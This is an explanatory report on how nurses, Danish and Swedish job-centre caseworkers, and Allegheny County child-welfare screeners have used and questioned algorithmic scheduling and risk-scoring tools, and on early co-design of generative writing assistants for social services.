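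The process had less to do with the hours people actually worked. Those who liked to bunch their shifts had more weeks of over 40 hours. Tucker and colleagues also report that staff who received warnings worked fewer shifts of 12 hours or more, but the averages in the same paper show higher warning scores among those who worked such shifts. Similarly, the paper's text links joint scheduling to longer weeks, whereas its averages show shorter ones. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, neither result is a good basis for designing software.

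Only 29% of those invited answered, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether supportive managers make staff more content or contented staff think better of their managers.

Tucker and colleagues note that under self-scheduling, less assertive employees may lose out to those who push for the best shifts. They cite a 2024 study of AI-generated self-rostering in a medical imaging department as an example of staff finding self-scheduling less fair than scheduling by a manager.

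### When people prefer unhealthy schedules

The Finnish results pose a problem for anyone who wants to improve well-being by building rosters around staff preferences. If nurses like long weeks followed by long breaks, software that uses a preference model will give them more of both. Tucker and colleagues list patterns that disturb sleep and increase fatigue: less than 11 hours between shifts, four or more nights in a row, shifts of 12 hours or more, and only one day off after night work. Working such schedules for many years is linked to a higher risk of type 2 diabetes, coronary heart disease and some cancers.

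One answer is to subtract a penalty for health risk from the preference score:

value of a roster = preference score − λ × health risk

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nurse gives 8 points to a fortnight of 12-hour shifts with a long break at the end, and 6 points to a fortnight of ordinary shifts. If the long shifts carry one unit of health risk and λ is 3, their value drops to 5 and the program assigns her the ordinary shifts. This protects her health by overriding her preference, which reduces the control over her schedule that was supposed to be good for her. A hard limit on long shifts would also override her preference, however strong it was.

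The case for overruling staff's choice of shifts is weaker than it may look. A nurse may bunch her shifts to look after a child or to make a long commute less often, and the strain of not managing these things also affects her health. The Finnish changes in working hours were small, and in Sweden staff who gave more weight to personal reasons were no more likely to work unhealthy patterns. However, a tired nurse is a danger to patients, and her colleagues have to cover the shifts she leaves empty.

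A tool that flags risky rosters but leaves the decision to the worker avoids most of this conflict. The Finnish evaluation tool works this way, and although the evidence for it is weak, it doesn't restrict staff's choices. If a hospital wants firm limits or a penalty, staff could help set them, much as Finnish wards already agree on their own rules for nights and weekends.

Advice is useful only if a healthier roster is possible. In the Swedish survey, 82% of respondents said their unit had too few staff for healthy schedules. Scheduling software can share out a shortage more or less fairly, but staff who use it to enter their shifts have no say over how many people the hospital hires.

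## Danish job centres: caseworkers question what the algorithm should predict

Nurses rarely get to choose the goal of rostering software, such as low cost or few refused requests. In Denmark's municipal job centres, software estimated whether a newly unemployed person would stay unemployed for a long time. Researchers asked caseworkers about this goal, and the caseworkers doubted that long-term unemployment was the most useful thing to predict. The software could also reduce their job control, which consists largely of discretion, the freedom to decide within the rules what a particular client needs.

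### The national profiling tool

The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment, known as STAR, had a national profiling tool running by the end of 2015. It covered people who had just begun to claim unemployment insurance. Institut for Menneskerettigheder (2020), in *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet*, explained how it worked. (The institute is Denmark's national human rights body, and the document is its complaint to the equal treatment board.)

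Before her first meeting, a jobseeker could answer ten questions on the website Jobnet about herself, her education and her job search. The software added data from public registers. A machine-learning model then compared her with earlier claimants and estimated whether she would be unemployed for more than six months. She got a receipt showing whether she was in the risk group.

A caseworker who opens a jobseeker's file might see the words "increased risk of long-term unemployment". The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* lists gender, age, residence, education, income, ethnicity and history of illness among the algorithm's inputs.

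A label like this describes a group. Suppose 60 out of 100 people with similar records stay unemployed for more than six months. A model with a 50% cut-off labels all 100 as at risk, including the 40 who find work sooner. The caseworker cannot tell from the label whether her client is one of those 40.

The tool was voluntary and made no automatic decisions, but people in the risk group could expect earlier and more frequent meetings, and anyone who missed one could lose their benefit. The model also used the jobseeker's origin, and STAR's guidance linked non-Western origin to high risk. One jobseeker, a Danish citizen who had studied political science, said this felt discriminatory. Several job centres dropped the tool while testing it because they found it stigmatising and unhelpful in conversations with clients.

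### Working with a risk score

*Algoritmer til beslutningsstøtte i det offentlige* (Flügge, Møller and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest look at caseworkers using such a score. It covers ASTA, a second, commercial tool that some municipalities bought as an addition to their case-management system. The study draws on 16 interviews with four caseworkers, all picked by the job centre, in Lyngby-Taarbæk, a municipality near Copenhagen.

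Without needing a form, ASTA used 50 variables to rate each new claimant's risk as low, medium or high once a week for the first four weeks. Staff called these ratings green, yellow and red. The job centre invited yellow and red clients to a first meeting after four to six weeks, and green clients after six to eight. By default, green clients then took an online job-search course, while the others saw a personal job broker every week. Caseworkers could decide otherwise, and their managers supported them in this, but they could not change the colour in the system.

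Three of the four caseworkers thought that the ratings did not match their experience. One estimated that around 250 of every 300 clients were rated yellow, which gave little help in deciding whom to see first. They could not explain why an older woman with arthritis and dyslexia was rated green while a carpenter two months out of work was rated yellow. Neither they nor their managers knew how accurate the ratings were. One variable counted how often a client had updated her job log, although in the first weeks many clients did not yet know they were supposed to keep one.

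The caseworkers disagreed about what ASTA was predicting. One thought long-term unemployment meant about six months and another about a year. A third called the term elastic, because a company director could reasonably take longer to find a job than a caseworker. The official statistical definition was being unemployed for at least 80% of a 52-week period, so the national tool could classify someone who found work after eight months as long-term unemployed, while the official statistics would not.

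The caseworkers' own evidence had weaknesses too. One caseworker pointed out that ASTA could not account for whether a client smelled, was very overweight or seemed likeable, which the caseworker considered decisive for getting a job. These impressions may well predict whom employers hire, but they can also easily reflect prejudice. Flügge and colleagues could not establish whether ASTA or the caseworkers predicted better.

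Schultz, the company that made ASTA, was planning to cut the number of variables to 30, and later said that its newest model could show which data had affected a rating. Schultz made these revisions independently of the study. The caseworkers could overrule ASTA in individual cases, but they had not helped to design it.

### Forecasting delays instead of people

In 2020, Naja Holten Møller, Irina Shklovski and Thomas Hildebrandt, computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, published a study that used participatory design with caseworkers in a job centre to explore what the goal of an algorithm should be. The caseworkers worried about how a risk score would affect their own judgement, especially of vulnerable clients.

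*We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that caseworkers who dealt with the long-term unemployed found that risk prediction did not fit their work. They wanted to shift attention from the individual to the organisation and use AI to forecast waiting times, such as the wait for a client's medical records. Møller suggested a related goal of quickly clarifying time frames for the most vulnerable clients.

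This would change the prediction target as well as the screen. A caseworker often needs medical records before she can officially recognise that someone is too ill to look for work, and until then the client may have to keep applying for jobs. With a forecast of the delay, she could request the records earlier or tell the client what to expect. A wrong forecast would disrupt someone's planning without labelling anyone.

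However, the national tool was meant to identify which newly unemployed people need help early, and a forecast of waiting times cannot do that. Someone who lost her job last week may not have any medical records to wait for. The disagreement over what to predict therefore arises partly because the targets concern different clients.

The caseworkers changed what the researchers thought was worth designing. Neither the university's account nor the later papers that discuss the study mention anyone building a forecast of waiting times, and STAR kept predicting individual risk until 2022. Quicker clarification remained a proposal. So did giving caseworkers real influence over the targets behind an algorithm, which Møller wanted but expected to be difficult and slow to achieve.

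Caseworkers at a larger workshop in autumn 2019 had different wishes. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller ran the workshop with the Danish Association of Social Workers for about 35 caseworkers from various public services, and reported on it in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021). They presented several kinds of AI and asked where AI could support a decision, where it could replace one, and where it should do neither. They then interviewed five job centre caseworkers.

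The caseworkers valued AI when it could strengthen their position. It might help them argue to managers that a case needed extra resources, or justify to clients their choice of a job placement programme. The first use could increase job control and affect workload, because a caseworker who can prove that a case is demanding is more likely to get time for it. The second gives her more power over the client, who may not want the programme.

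### The categories nobody writes down

Choosing a better outcome to predict is of little use if the data do not record what matters in a case. Petersen and colleagues spent four weeks, spread over seven months in 2018 and 2019, at a large job centre in the Copenhagen region. They observed and interviewed seven caseworkers who handled cash benefits, a form of social assistance. Computer scientists in the same project were trying to predict long-term unemployment from old cases, as the municipality wanted. To do this, they needed to know, among other things, whether a case had ended with a job. But when a client left an official category, the recorded reason was most often "other" or "change to other match group".

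The two main official categories, or match groups, were "2.2" and "2.3". People in 2.2 were ready to work, meaning they could take a full-time job within three months. People in 2.3 had other problems to deal with first. The caseworkers found these categories too crude, so they added their own. A "light" 2.3 might manage a part-time job with the right support, while work was unrealistic for a "heavy" 2.3. "Coming 2.3's" were still waiting for the documents that would let them change category.

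Caseworkers' informal categories affected what happened to clients. One caseworker who ran a course in job skills invited only "the best 2.3's". Teams also used them to match each client with the colleague best at handling problems such as addiction or mental illness. Categories that identified clients who might be violent helped caseworkers protect themselves in meetings.

The official category could be badly wrong. One man had not worked for eight years but was still a 2.2 because his caseworker lacked the documentation to move him. Managers, under political pressure to get more people into work, also made it harder to move clients to 2.3. A model trained on the official categories would partly predict whose paperwork was complete. It would also miss the "coming 2.3's", who were held up by the kind of delay that caseworkers in the 2020 study wanted to forecast.

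The caseworkers could have recorded their categories, but they refused on moral grounds. Clients have the right to read their files, and one caseworker asked how anybody would feel being called "heavy" or "light". The caseworkers thought outsiders would misunderstand the words, and feared that a bad label would stick to someone whose behaviour had since changed, as they had often seen happen.

These caseworkers wanted some of their invisible work to stay unrecorded, whereas the hotel housekeepers had wanted more of their uncredited work on record. If a designer added a "heavy or light" field to the system, a passing judgement between colleagues would become permanent data, and caseworkers would probably stop entering what they really thought.

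The informal categories included "the lazy" and "the psychopaths", and keeping them secret puts clients at a disadvantage, because a client cannot challenge a description she has never seen. Leaving such words out of the file protects her feelings, but it also means the caseworker never has to defend using them.

Missing data are only part of the difficulty. In *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*, a dissertation based on three years of fieldwork in two Danish municipalities, Petersen (2021) argues that caseworkers exercise discretion together and negotiate it from case to case. One of its papers, on co-designing AI with caseworkers, is titled *Modelling a Process that "Doesn't Really Exist"*.

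A client whom Petersen and colleagues call Lene shows why such a process is hard to model. The law required her to apply for at least two jobs a week. Her caseworker, who thought she struggled even to get up in the morning, asked for two applications in two weeks and did not report her to the team that imposed sanctions. A model based on the law would contain a step that the caseworker skipped, but one based on what the caseworker did would build an unlawful exception into the software. Caseworkers and designers cannot settle this between themselves because neither group can change the law.

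### Testing caseworkers' judgement in Sweden

The Danish studies show that caseworkers know things the data do not contain, but not that this knowledge leads to better decisions. Rambjer (2025) tested whether it does, using Swedish data from 2022, in *Prediction versus Discretion*, a study from Uppsala University.

Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work. It recommends that people with poor prospects join a support programme, such as job-search coaching or training, and that the rest search on their own. A caseworker then makes the decision. Jobseekers book their first meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, so they are assigned almost at random. Differences between caseworkers' results should therefore reflect their decisions rather than differences in their clients.

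Rambjer separates two aims that a risk score tends to blur. One is to help the people most likely to stay unemployed, and the other is to put people where a programme helps most. The benefit of a programme is:

gain = P(job with the programme) − P(job without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one place and two candidates:

| | Chance of a job without the programme | Chance with it | Gain |
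|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| **Björn** | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

An algorithm that ranks people by risk gives the place to Anna. A caseworker who gives it to Björn instead does more for total employment but leaves Anna, who is needier, without help. Even perfect risk predictions would not settle which choice is right, so a caseworker could in principle improve on the algorithm.

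On average, the Swedish caseworkers did not do better than the algorithm. To measure the first aim, Rambjer looked at the share of people left to search alone who found work. For a given number of programme places, this share is higher when the places go to those who most need them. Nobody can observe how people on a programme would have done without it, so Rambjer estimated the algorithm's result from differences between caseworkers, some of whom used programmes more than others. The share was 1.3 percentage points (2.2%) lower than if the caseworkers had always followed the algorithm, and only 20% of them did better than it. Caseworkers also did worse than the algorithm on the second aim, since departing from its recommendations lowered employment.

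Poor forecasting was probably not the whole reason. Caseworkers had to record why they departed from a programme recommendation, and the people they described as having a high chance of finding work did better than a random selection would have. Beating random selection is a weak test, but it suggests that caseworkers had some skill at prediction and were also pursuing other goals. Fairness may have been one of them. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects justified, and caseworkers corrected for this by sending more native Swedes to the programmes. Employment then fell among the natives and did not change among the immigrants.

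These results are evidence against any general claim that discretion improves decisions, but the study's conditions were unfavourable to the Danish caseworkers' argument. The Swedish caseworkers met jobseekers remotely, for the first time, within two weeks of registration, and jobseekers had no personal caseworker afterwards. Danish caseworkers drew much of their knowledge from repeated meetings. The Swedish study also left out people who needed an interpreter, because they went to local offices. It measured success by employment, the goal that the Copenhagen researchers and caseworkers had questioned, so clarifying a sick client's situation sooner would not count as a success.

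### What jobseekers want

Discretion may be good for caseworkers even where it makes their decisions slightly worse, but the worse decisions then harm jobseekers. If only caseworkers take part in co-design, jobseekers have no say in this trade-off. *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a co-design workshop in Berlin with 13 unemployed migrants, most of them refugees. The participants drew the online services they wanted on poster-sized screenshots of the employment service's website. They also reviewed a translated Dutch profiling questionnaire and played consultants arguing for new services.

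On some points they agreed with the Danish caseworkers. They valued conversations with a counsellor, and one said that a computer could not consider personality. Most did not object to profiling if it gave them a sense of direction, but they did not want officials to use it to deny them help or pressure them. "But there is enough pressure," one participant said. A low score might discourage one person, while another hoped to learn from it.

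This conflicts with what caseworkers asked for at the 2019 workshop in Denmark. A caseworker who uses AI to back up her choice of programme may feel more secure. The same output puts more pressure on a client who thinks the programme is pointless but could lose her benefit by refusing it. Some Berlin participants had also suffered from how counsellors used their freedom. One woman had to stand outside the door during an appointment, and a university graduate was offered supermarket jobs. Giving counsellors more control would not have helped either of them.

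The workshop was small and all its participants came from one training course, so it cannot show what Danish claimants would choose. Scott and colleagues conclude that adjusting the software is not enough while employment services focus on rationing help.

The two groups' interests can also coincide, since neither benefits much from a right to overrule the software if staff are afraid to use it. Scott and colleagues cite a Polish profiling system, in use from 2014 to 2019, whose automatic classification staff accepted in 99.4% of cases. A participant in another of their workshops said that the system recorded every time a counsellor overruled it, and that some counsellors feared it was there to monitor them. Jobseekers could not appeal against their profile.

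### The end of the score and of the compulsory job centre

In June 2021, STAR (2021) interviewed caseworkers and managers at eight job centres and two unemployment insurance funds, along with eight jobseekers, about the national tool. STAR struggled to find participants and suspected this was because job centres were not using the tool. Caseworkers who did use it relied mainly on the jobseeker's answers to the ten questions. Some believed they could judge risk better than a statistical model, though the later Swedish results give some reason to doubt this. Few linked the score to any particular help.

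The employment minister, Peter Hummelgaard, announced the end of the score in a letter to parliament, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2022). Besides the limited use, he cited data protection principles, under which authorities may collect only the personal data they need. Some jobseekers had not realised that the tool was voluntary or that it calculated a risk. The ten questions stayed because 80,000 to 140,000 people answered them each year and the answers gave jobseekers and caseworkers a starting point for their first meeting.

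Judging by these official reasons, caseworkers affected the tool more by ignoring it than by taking part in workshops. Four months after the closure, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Afgørelse fra Ligebehandlingsnævnet og udtalelse fra Datatilsynet om profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2022) reported that the equal treatment board had found the tool's use of origin lawful, despite charges of discrimination. The letter also reported the data protection authority's opinion that municipalities needed a basis in national law to use ASTA. STAR concluded that they had no direct legal basis, and asked the municipalities' association and Schultz to comply.

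*The politics of algorithmic profiling of unemployed* (2025) traces the dispute over the national tool from 2014 to 2022 and identifies five standards by which people judged it: accuracy, efficiency, equity, privacy and discretion. Discretion is close to job control, but none of the Danish studies measured whether the score affected caseworkers' strain or health.

The job centres have since changed. A political agreement of April 2025, Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025), promised more dignity, more freedom and fewer rules. Under the reform, municipalities no longer have to run a job centre from 1 February 2026, though the City of Copenhagen's employment committee decided to keep the name (Københavns Kommune, 2026). The reform is also meant to save 2.7 billion kroner by 2030, about one krone in four according to KL, the municipalities' association.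 The union HK Kommunal reported that some municipalities were already dismissing specialised staff who had worked on mentoring.

Since 1 July 2026, a jobseeker has needed only two meetings with the municipality in the first six months, according to union economist Erik Bjørsted in Børsen's *Færre krav til kommunerne må ikke gå ud over de ledige* (2026). The requirement was six in 2021. Municipalities can also exempt one in four unemployed people from both meetings and programmes.

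Somebody has to choose who will be in that quarter, and a risk score is an obvious way to do it. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's timetable for the reform includes a legal basis for municipalities to process personal data in AI systems from 1 February 2026, but does not specify whether this covers risk scores. If municipalities bring the scores back, caseworkers will have fewer meetings in which to find out what a score has missed.

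## Child welfare in Pennsylvania: workers and a risk score

At the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a high risk score set the default decision, and staff who disagreed had to justify their disagreement. Danish job centres, by contrast, could ignore the national profiling tool, and some did. The county introduced its tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. The hotline's workers had been using it for about five years when researchers asked them in detail how they would redesign it.

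### How the tool worked

The hotline took about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). When someone such as a teacher or relative reported a worry about a child, a call screener gathered the details, looked up the family in the county's records and recommended whether to "screen in" the call, which meant sending a caseworker to investigate. A supervisor made the final decision. A child could die if the county wrongly screened out a call, but unnecessary investigations put families through an ordeal.

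The records held hundreds of items on each family, far more than a screener could weigh systematically. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the first version of the tool reduced them to one number. Two models, trained on calls from 2010 to 2014, made separate forecasts for each child. One estimated the probability that the county would later place the child outside the home, and the other the probability of another call about the child. The inputs included demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice records and behavioural health records. The software converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of cases, and displayed the highest:

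displayed score = the highest placement or re-referral score of any child in the call

Here is an invented example with two children:

| | Placement score | Re-referral score |
|---|---|---|
| **Younger child** | 11 | 16 |
| **Older child** | 14 | 19 |

The screener would see a 19, but the default decision depended only on the placement scores. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. This family's highest placement score is 14, so it would not get the label. Even when the label appeared, a supervisor could approve screening the call out. The law required an investigation for some calls, such as those about sexual abuse or bodily injury, whatever the score.

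### What the screeners knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors. By then the score ran from low to high risk of placement, and the threshold was still 18. The researchers listened while screeners took 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They asked the workers to think aloud and interviewed all 13 afterwards.

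The workers relied heavily on what they learned by phone. They believed some families had high scores mainly because separated parents kept reporting each other in a custody dispute. Each retaliatory report added to the family's history, which could raise the next score. In another case, the workers overrode a score that seemed high because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also investigated a family with a low score because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting, and the tool had no information about the visit.

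The workers' knowledge of the tool itself was patchier. The county published a good deal about the model but deliberately told its own staff little, in case they adjusted their entries to get the score they wanted. So the workers experimented by betting on what a score would be and by running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Some of their conclusions were wrong. Several believed that every extra person in a report raised the score. Extra parents and alleged perpetrators did raise it, but extra children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

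Withholding information from staff did not stop them from adjusting their entries either. One participant held back when choosing allegation categories, for fear of raising the score unfairly.

### Safety today or removal within two years

The workers disagreed with the tool's prediction target, and better information would not have settled the disagreement. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the tool predicted what might happen over two years. Its designers chose the longer period to balance the staff's attention to immediate danger. One argument for this is that someone who judges each call separately may miss neglect that builds up slowly.

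Some workers thought a long-range forecast should not influence a screening decision. Others were open to it but did not know how to combine it with what they had just heard. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported for truancy who gets a high score because of the family's past contact with programmes. The supervisor did not think that missing school put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk, and the programmes were unrelated to the truancy.

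A screener also pointed out that only the agency could remove a child. An investigation therefore made removal more likely, and the model was partly predicting the county's own behaviour. The same screener had understood that the tool would find families the agency might otherwise miss, but it kept flagging families the agency already knew well.

### Being measured against the score

An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but workers sensed that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement. One screener told the researchers that the tool had never changed a recommendation, then switched from screening a call out to screening it in after seeing a high score that was below the mandatory threshold.

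Staff also had to write out their reasons for overriding the label. The designers had included this step to make people reflect and to collect feedback on the tool, but workers found it tedious and rarely got a useful reply. Some replies only explained why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one worker said. Several had stopped sending comments, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

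The pressure also came from caseworkers, who complained to one supervisor about being sent to investigate families for no good reason. They did not see the scores, so the supervisor could not easily explain that a high score was the reason for the decision. One screener estimated that if the hotline always followed the tool, the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers.

In terms of the job demand-control model, the staff formally kept their discretion, but using it required extra writing and risked giving them a bad reputation. This could cause strain, although Kawakami and colleagues did not measure strain or health.

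Some workers resented the tool, but all four supervisors and some of the screeners used the score when they were unsure. One screener found it a useful check on personal bias, such as the moral judgement a dirty house might provoke, and another thought that decisions had become more consistent. Scores between about 10 and 14 were the least helpful, because they gave an undecided worker no direction.

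Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found a similar pattern in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their judgment, they pointed to its reliance on old data and lack of context, and they seldom changed their decision. They did not object to algorithms on principle.

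### What workers wanted on the screen

The Allegheny workers wanted the interface to show which factors and which family members had raised a score, and by how much. One asked for the top three influences, to make the tool feel more like a collaborator and less like a boss. Another wanted to remove an item from the calculation and see how the score changed. Workers also wanted explanations of middling scores and help justifying decisions to the people affected.

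Researchers have tested some of these ideas with screeners in Colorado, whose department was introducing a similar score from 1 to 20. According to MIT News, teams there spent about ten minutes on each case, most of it discussing risk factors. The researchers therefore designed a screen that showed how each factor had influenced the score. Healthcare IT News reports that more than 90% of the screeners found the screen useful, and that it generally increased their trust in the model.

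The Colorado screeners disliked another design, which compared the current case with past cases that had similar scores. They mainly wanted to know why the model disagreed with their intuition, and they couldn't learn that from a list of other families. Two families with similar records can still differ in an important way, such as whether the father still lives at home. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues also used design concepts in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* to study what made AI-assisted decisions difficult for child welfare workers, and the paper's title reflects a similar impatience with such comparisons.

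The features that workers like may not improve their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of factors might have helped the Allegheny staff notice mistakes in the data, but could equally have led them to stop checking the original records. A detailed explanation of a two-year forecast is also of limited use to a worker who needs to know whether a child is safe tonight.

### When the displayed score was wrong

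The best evidence on the workers' judgement comes from a fault that the county discovered after the tool went live. Database queries sometimes returned zero for families that did have a history, so the screen showed the wrong score. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017, covering the 19 months before the tool and the 17 months after. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation and calls without a score, which left 11,802 calls.

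The tool changed which calls the county investigated, though the share investigated stayed at around 45%. Among calls whose correct score required the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The staff did not follow the tool blindly, though. They investigated only 66% of the calls that displayed the label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They were better still at spotting scores that were too low, as the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15 show:

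| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of those then accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| **Too low** | almost 60% | more than half |
| **Correct or too high** | around 30% | 15% |

The last column gives some independent support for the workers' choices. After an investigation, a caseworker decided whether to open a case and offer the family services. Kawakami and colleagues report that caseworkers did not see the score. But the decision to offer services is another official's judgment, so it does not prove that a child was in danger.

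Staff were better at catching scores that understated a child's risk than scores that overstated it. Outside the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct scores.

The study is strong evidence for letting people overrule a faulty tool, because the decisions were real and nobody had planned the errors. It doesn't show that the workers could do better than a tool that was working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the model's corrected score as their standard, and the staff could look up the records that the fault had hidden from the model. Details from phone calls, such as a custody dispute or a visiting relative, may have further improved the workers' decisions, but the study did not test this separately. In Rambjer's Swedish study, where the algorithm had no such fault, caseworkers did slightly worse than the algorithm.

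The skill may also fade. The workers in the study had learned to read the records before there was a score, but when Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never worked without one.

Some evidence also favours the tool. The share of investigations that ended without the county offering services fell from 63% to 56% after the tool's introduction. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed.

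### Racial disparities

Critics feared that a score built on official records would count against Black families. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared racial disparities in screening with and without the workers' discretion, and found that the workers reduced them. In a summary that GroupLens published under the same title (2022), the researchers say the workers did this whether or not they intended to. They quote a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

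This kind of reasoning can narrow a racial gap even if the worker isn't thinking about race. If Black parents are more likely to have an old conviction on record, a model that counts old convictions will tend to give their families higher scores. A worker who gives those convictions less weight will offset some of that difference.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what changed when the tool arrived. The share of Black children whose calls led to an investigation fell slightly, and the share of white children rose slightly. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, that share rose for both groups, and a little more for white children. Staff did not seem more willing to override the tool for one group than for the other.

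The two results are compatible, because workers can reduce the disparity in a tool's recommendations even if introducing the tool hardly changes the disparity in the county's decisions. A smaller disparity could mean that fewer Black families faced needless investigations, that workers overlooked some real risks, or both, so it does not show that each decision was right.

### What the county changed

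The county made at least one change in response to its workers, who had wanted the score to reflect what the caller was alleging. In 2018 it added the type of allegation to the model. This gave workers some influence over the data, through broad categories such as "neglect" or "caregiver substance abuse". A screener could select "parent/child conflict" but had no way to make the score account for a caller's misunderstanding of another culture's way of raising children.

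Some people who benefited from this change did not know about it. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that allegations had no effect on the score, then added two allegations to a case and saw the score rise. In November 2018 the county also stopped using public welfare records, yet a supervisor interviewed years later still thought receiving public assistance raised scores. The county had withheld details about the tool to prevent manipulation, which also hid these improvements from workers.

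The workers' larger objection was to the two-year target, and it had not led to a new target by the time of those interviews. Kawakami and colleagues recommended that agencies work with staff and affected families to design both the prediction targets and the measures used to judge staff decisions.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes another approach, training the model on decisions on which workers consistently agree. Workers would then influence the model through their ordinary work, without attending a workshop. But some of the Allegheny staff followed the score because they felt watched, and this method could count their compliance as agreement.

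All these studies describe the hotline between 2015 and about 2021, so they cover the tool's early years and not what screeners see in 2026.

### Deciding whether to build a tool at all

In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) cite the Allegheny tool among public systems whose design clashed with workers' needs. They argue that many such failures begin when an agency chooses the problem, long before staff see the tool. Once a team has invested in an idea, it is reluctant to consider alternatives. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, used a fraud detection system for more than two years before realising that over 90% of flagged cases were false alarms.

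Their guidebook is a set of questions for an agency to discuss before it commits itself. The researchers approached 19 American agencies, and four took part, along with three community advocacy groups. Between November 2022 and June 2023 they worked with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. They had trouble reaching enough frontline workers through the agencies, so they also recruited social work students with field experience.

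Most sessions were one-to-one and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Each participant first suggested questions that an agency ought to ask, while a researcher wrote them on a shared online board. Only then did the participant see what earlier participants had suggested, so that the existing list would not steer their ideas. The researchers merged and sorted the questions between sessions and ended up with 132:

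| Topic | Questions | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals and intended use** | 52 | If the tool achieved its goal perfectly, what new problems might that cause elsewhere? |
| **Society and law** | 38 | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| **Data and modelling** | 18 | Has the meaning of a recorded category changed over time? |
| **Running the tool** | 24 | Who will monitor it, and how does that team compare with the ideal one? |

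A facilitator picks the topics, invites people and leads a workshop, then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any further tasks and the main arguments against it. The agency publishes the report and invites comments. The researchers originally wanted to require everyone's agreement before a project could proceed, but dropped the requirement because participants thought it was impractical. Frontline workers can therefore have their objections recorded, but they can't stop a project.

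Such a discussion might prevent situations like one an analyst described. Agency leaders had asked for a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected any. The analyst's team tried to talk them out of it because the model would raise too many false alarms and produce more referrals than anyone could investigate. The analyst felt that the leaders had liked the idea of an algorithm before they knew what problem it would solve.

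Frontline workers wanted to take part but disagreed on how. One thought attendance should be compulsory, since busy people would otherwise skip the workshops and those who came might not be typical. The same worker said that social workers are "our clients' best advocates but not for ourselves", and that they might prefer to meet separately first and bring a written statement to the joint meeting.

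The experience in Allegheny County is a reason to invite frontline workers to the workshop on data and modelling, which the guidebook suggests might include only AI specialists. Screeners there knew that a string of calls could come from a custody dispute, and that a father in the records might have no contact with his child. A specialist looking at the same database would see only a number of referrals and a list of relatives.

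The agencies planned to explore the guidebook in pilots. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues say its effect in practice still needs study. On their website, *Situate AI Guidebook*, they call the first version a work in progress.

If an agency asks workers before it decides to build a tool, they have a chance to influence what it predicts or to argue that no tool is needed. But they will know less then about how the tool would fail. The Allegheny screeners' criticism was precise because they had used the score on real families for years. An agency could learn some of this early by having screeners run a prototype on calls they have already handled, before it signs a contract or sets a default. Such a trial would probably have revealed the custody disputes, but it would not have revealed the monthly meetings about overrides, which began to matter only once managers could count how often people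 disagreed with the tool.

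## Social workers and peer supporters build writing and planning assistants

The Allegheny screeners gave researchers ideas about a tool that was already in use. Two later projects, one in Southeast Asia and one in New Jersey, consulted workers before there was a tool. Both used generative AI, which writes new text in response to instructions. A writing assistant can draft a worker's report, assess her client and plan her next session. It can therefore do much more of her work than a risk score, which gives her one number to accept or reject, and this can include work she would have learned from.

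### From the workshops to the tool

For *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) worked with two government-funded agencies in an unnamed Southeast Asian country. One agency handled family cases and the other worked with schools and young people. Twenty-seven practitioners, from youth workers to directors, attended two 90-minute workshops in November 2023. The researchers first demonstrated what ChatGPT did well and badly. The practitioners then worked in groups of four to six, where they wrote their difficulties at work on sticky notes, sketched tools that might help and listed their concerns.

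Paperwork was a major complaint. Staff had to document "anything and everything" and often rewrote the same content for colleagues and other agencies. Assessing a case was also hard because staff had to piece it together from many pages of notes and could miss a warning sign. Directors added that some staff knew what to do in practice but struggled to put it in writing.

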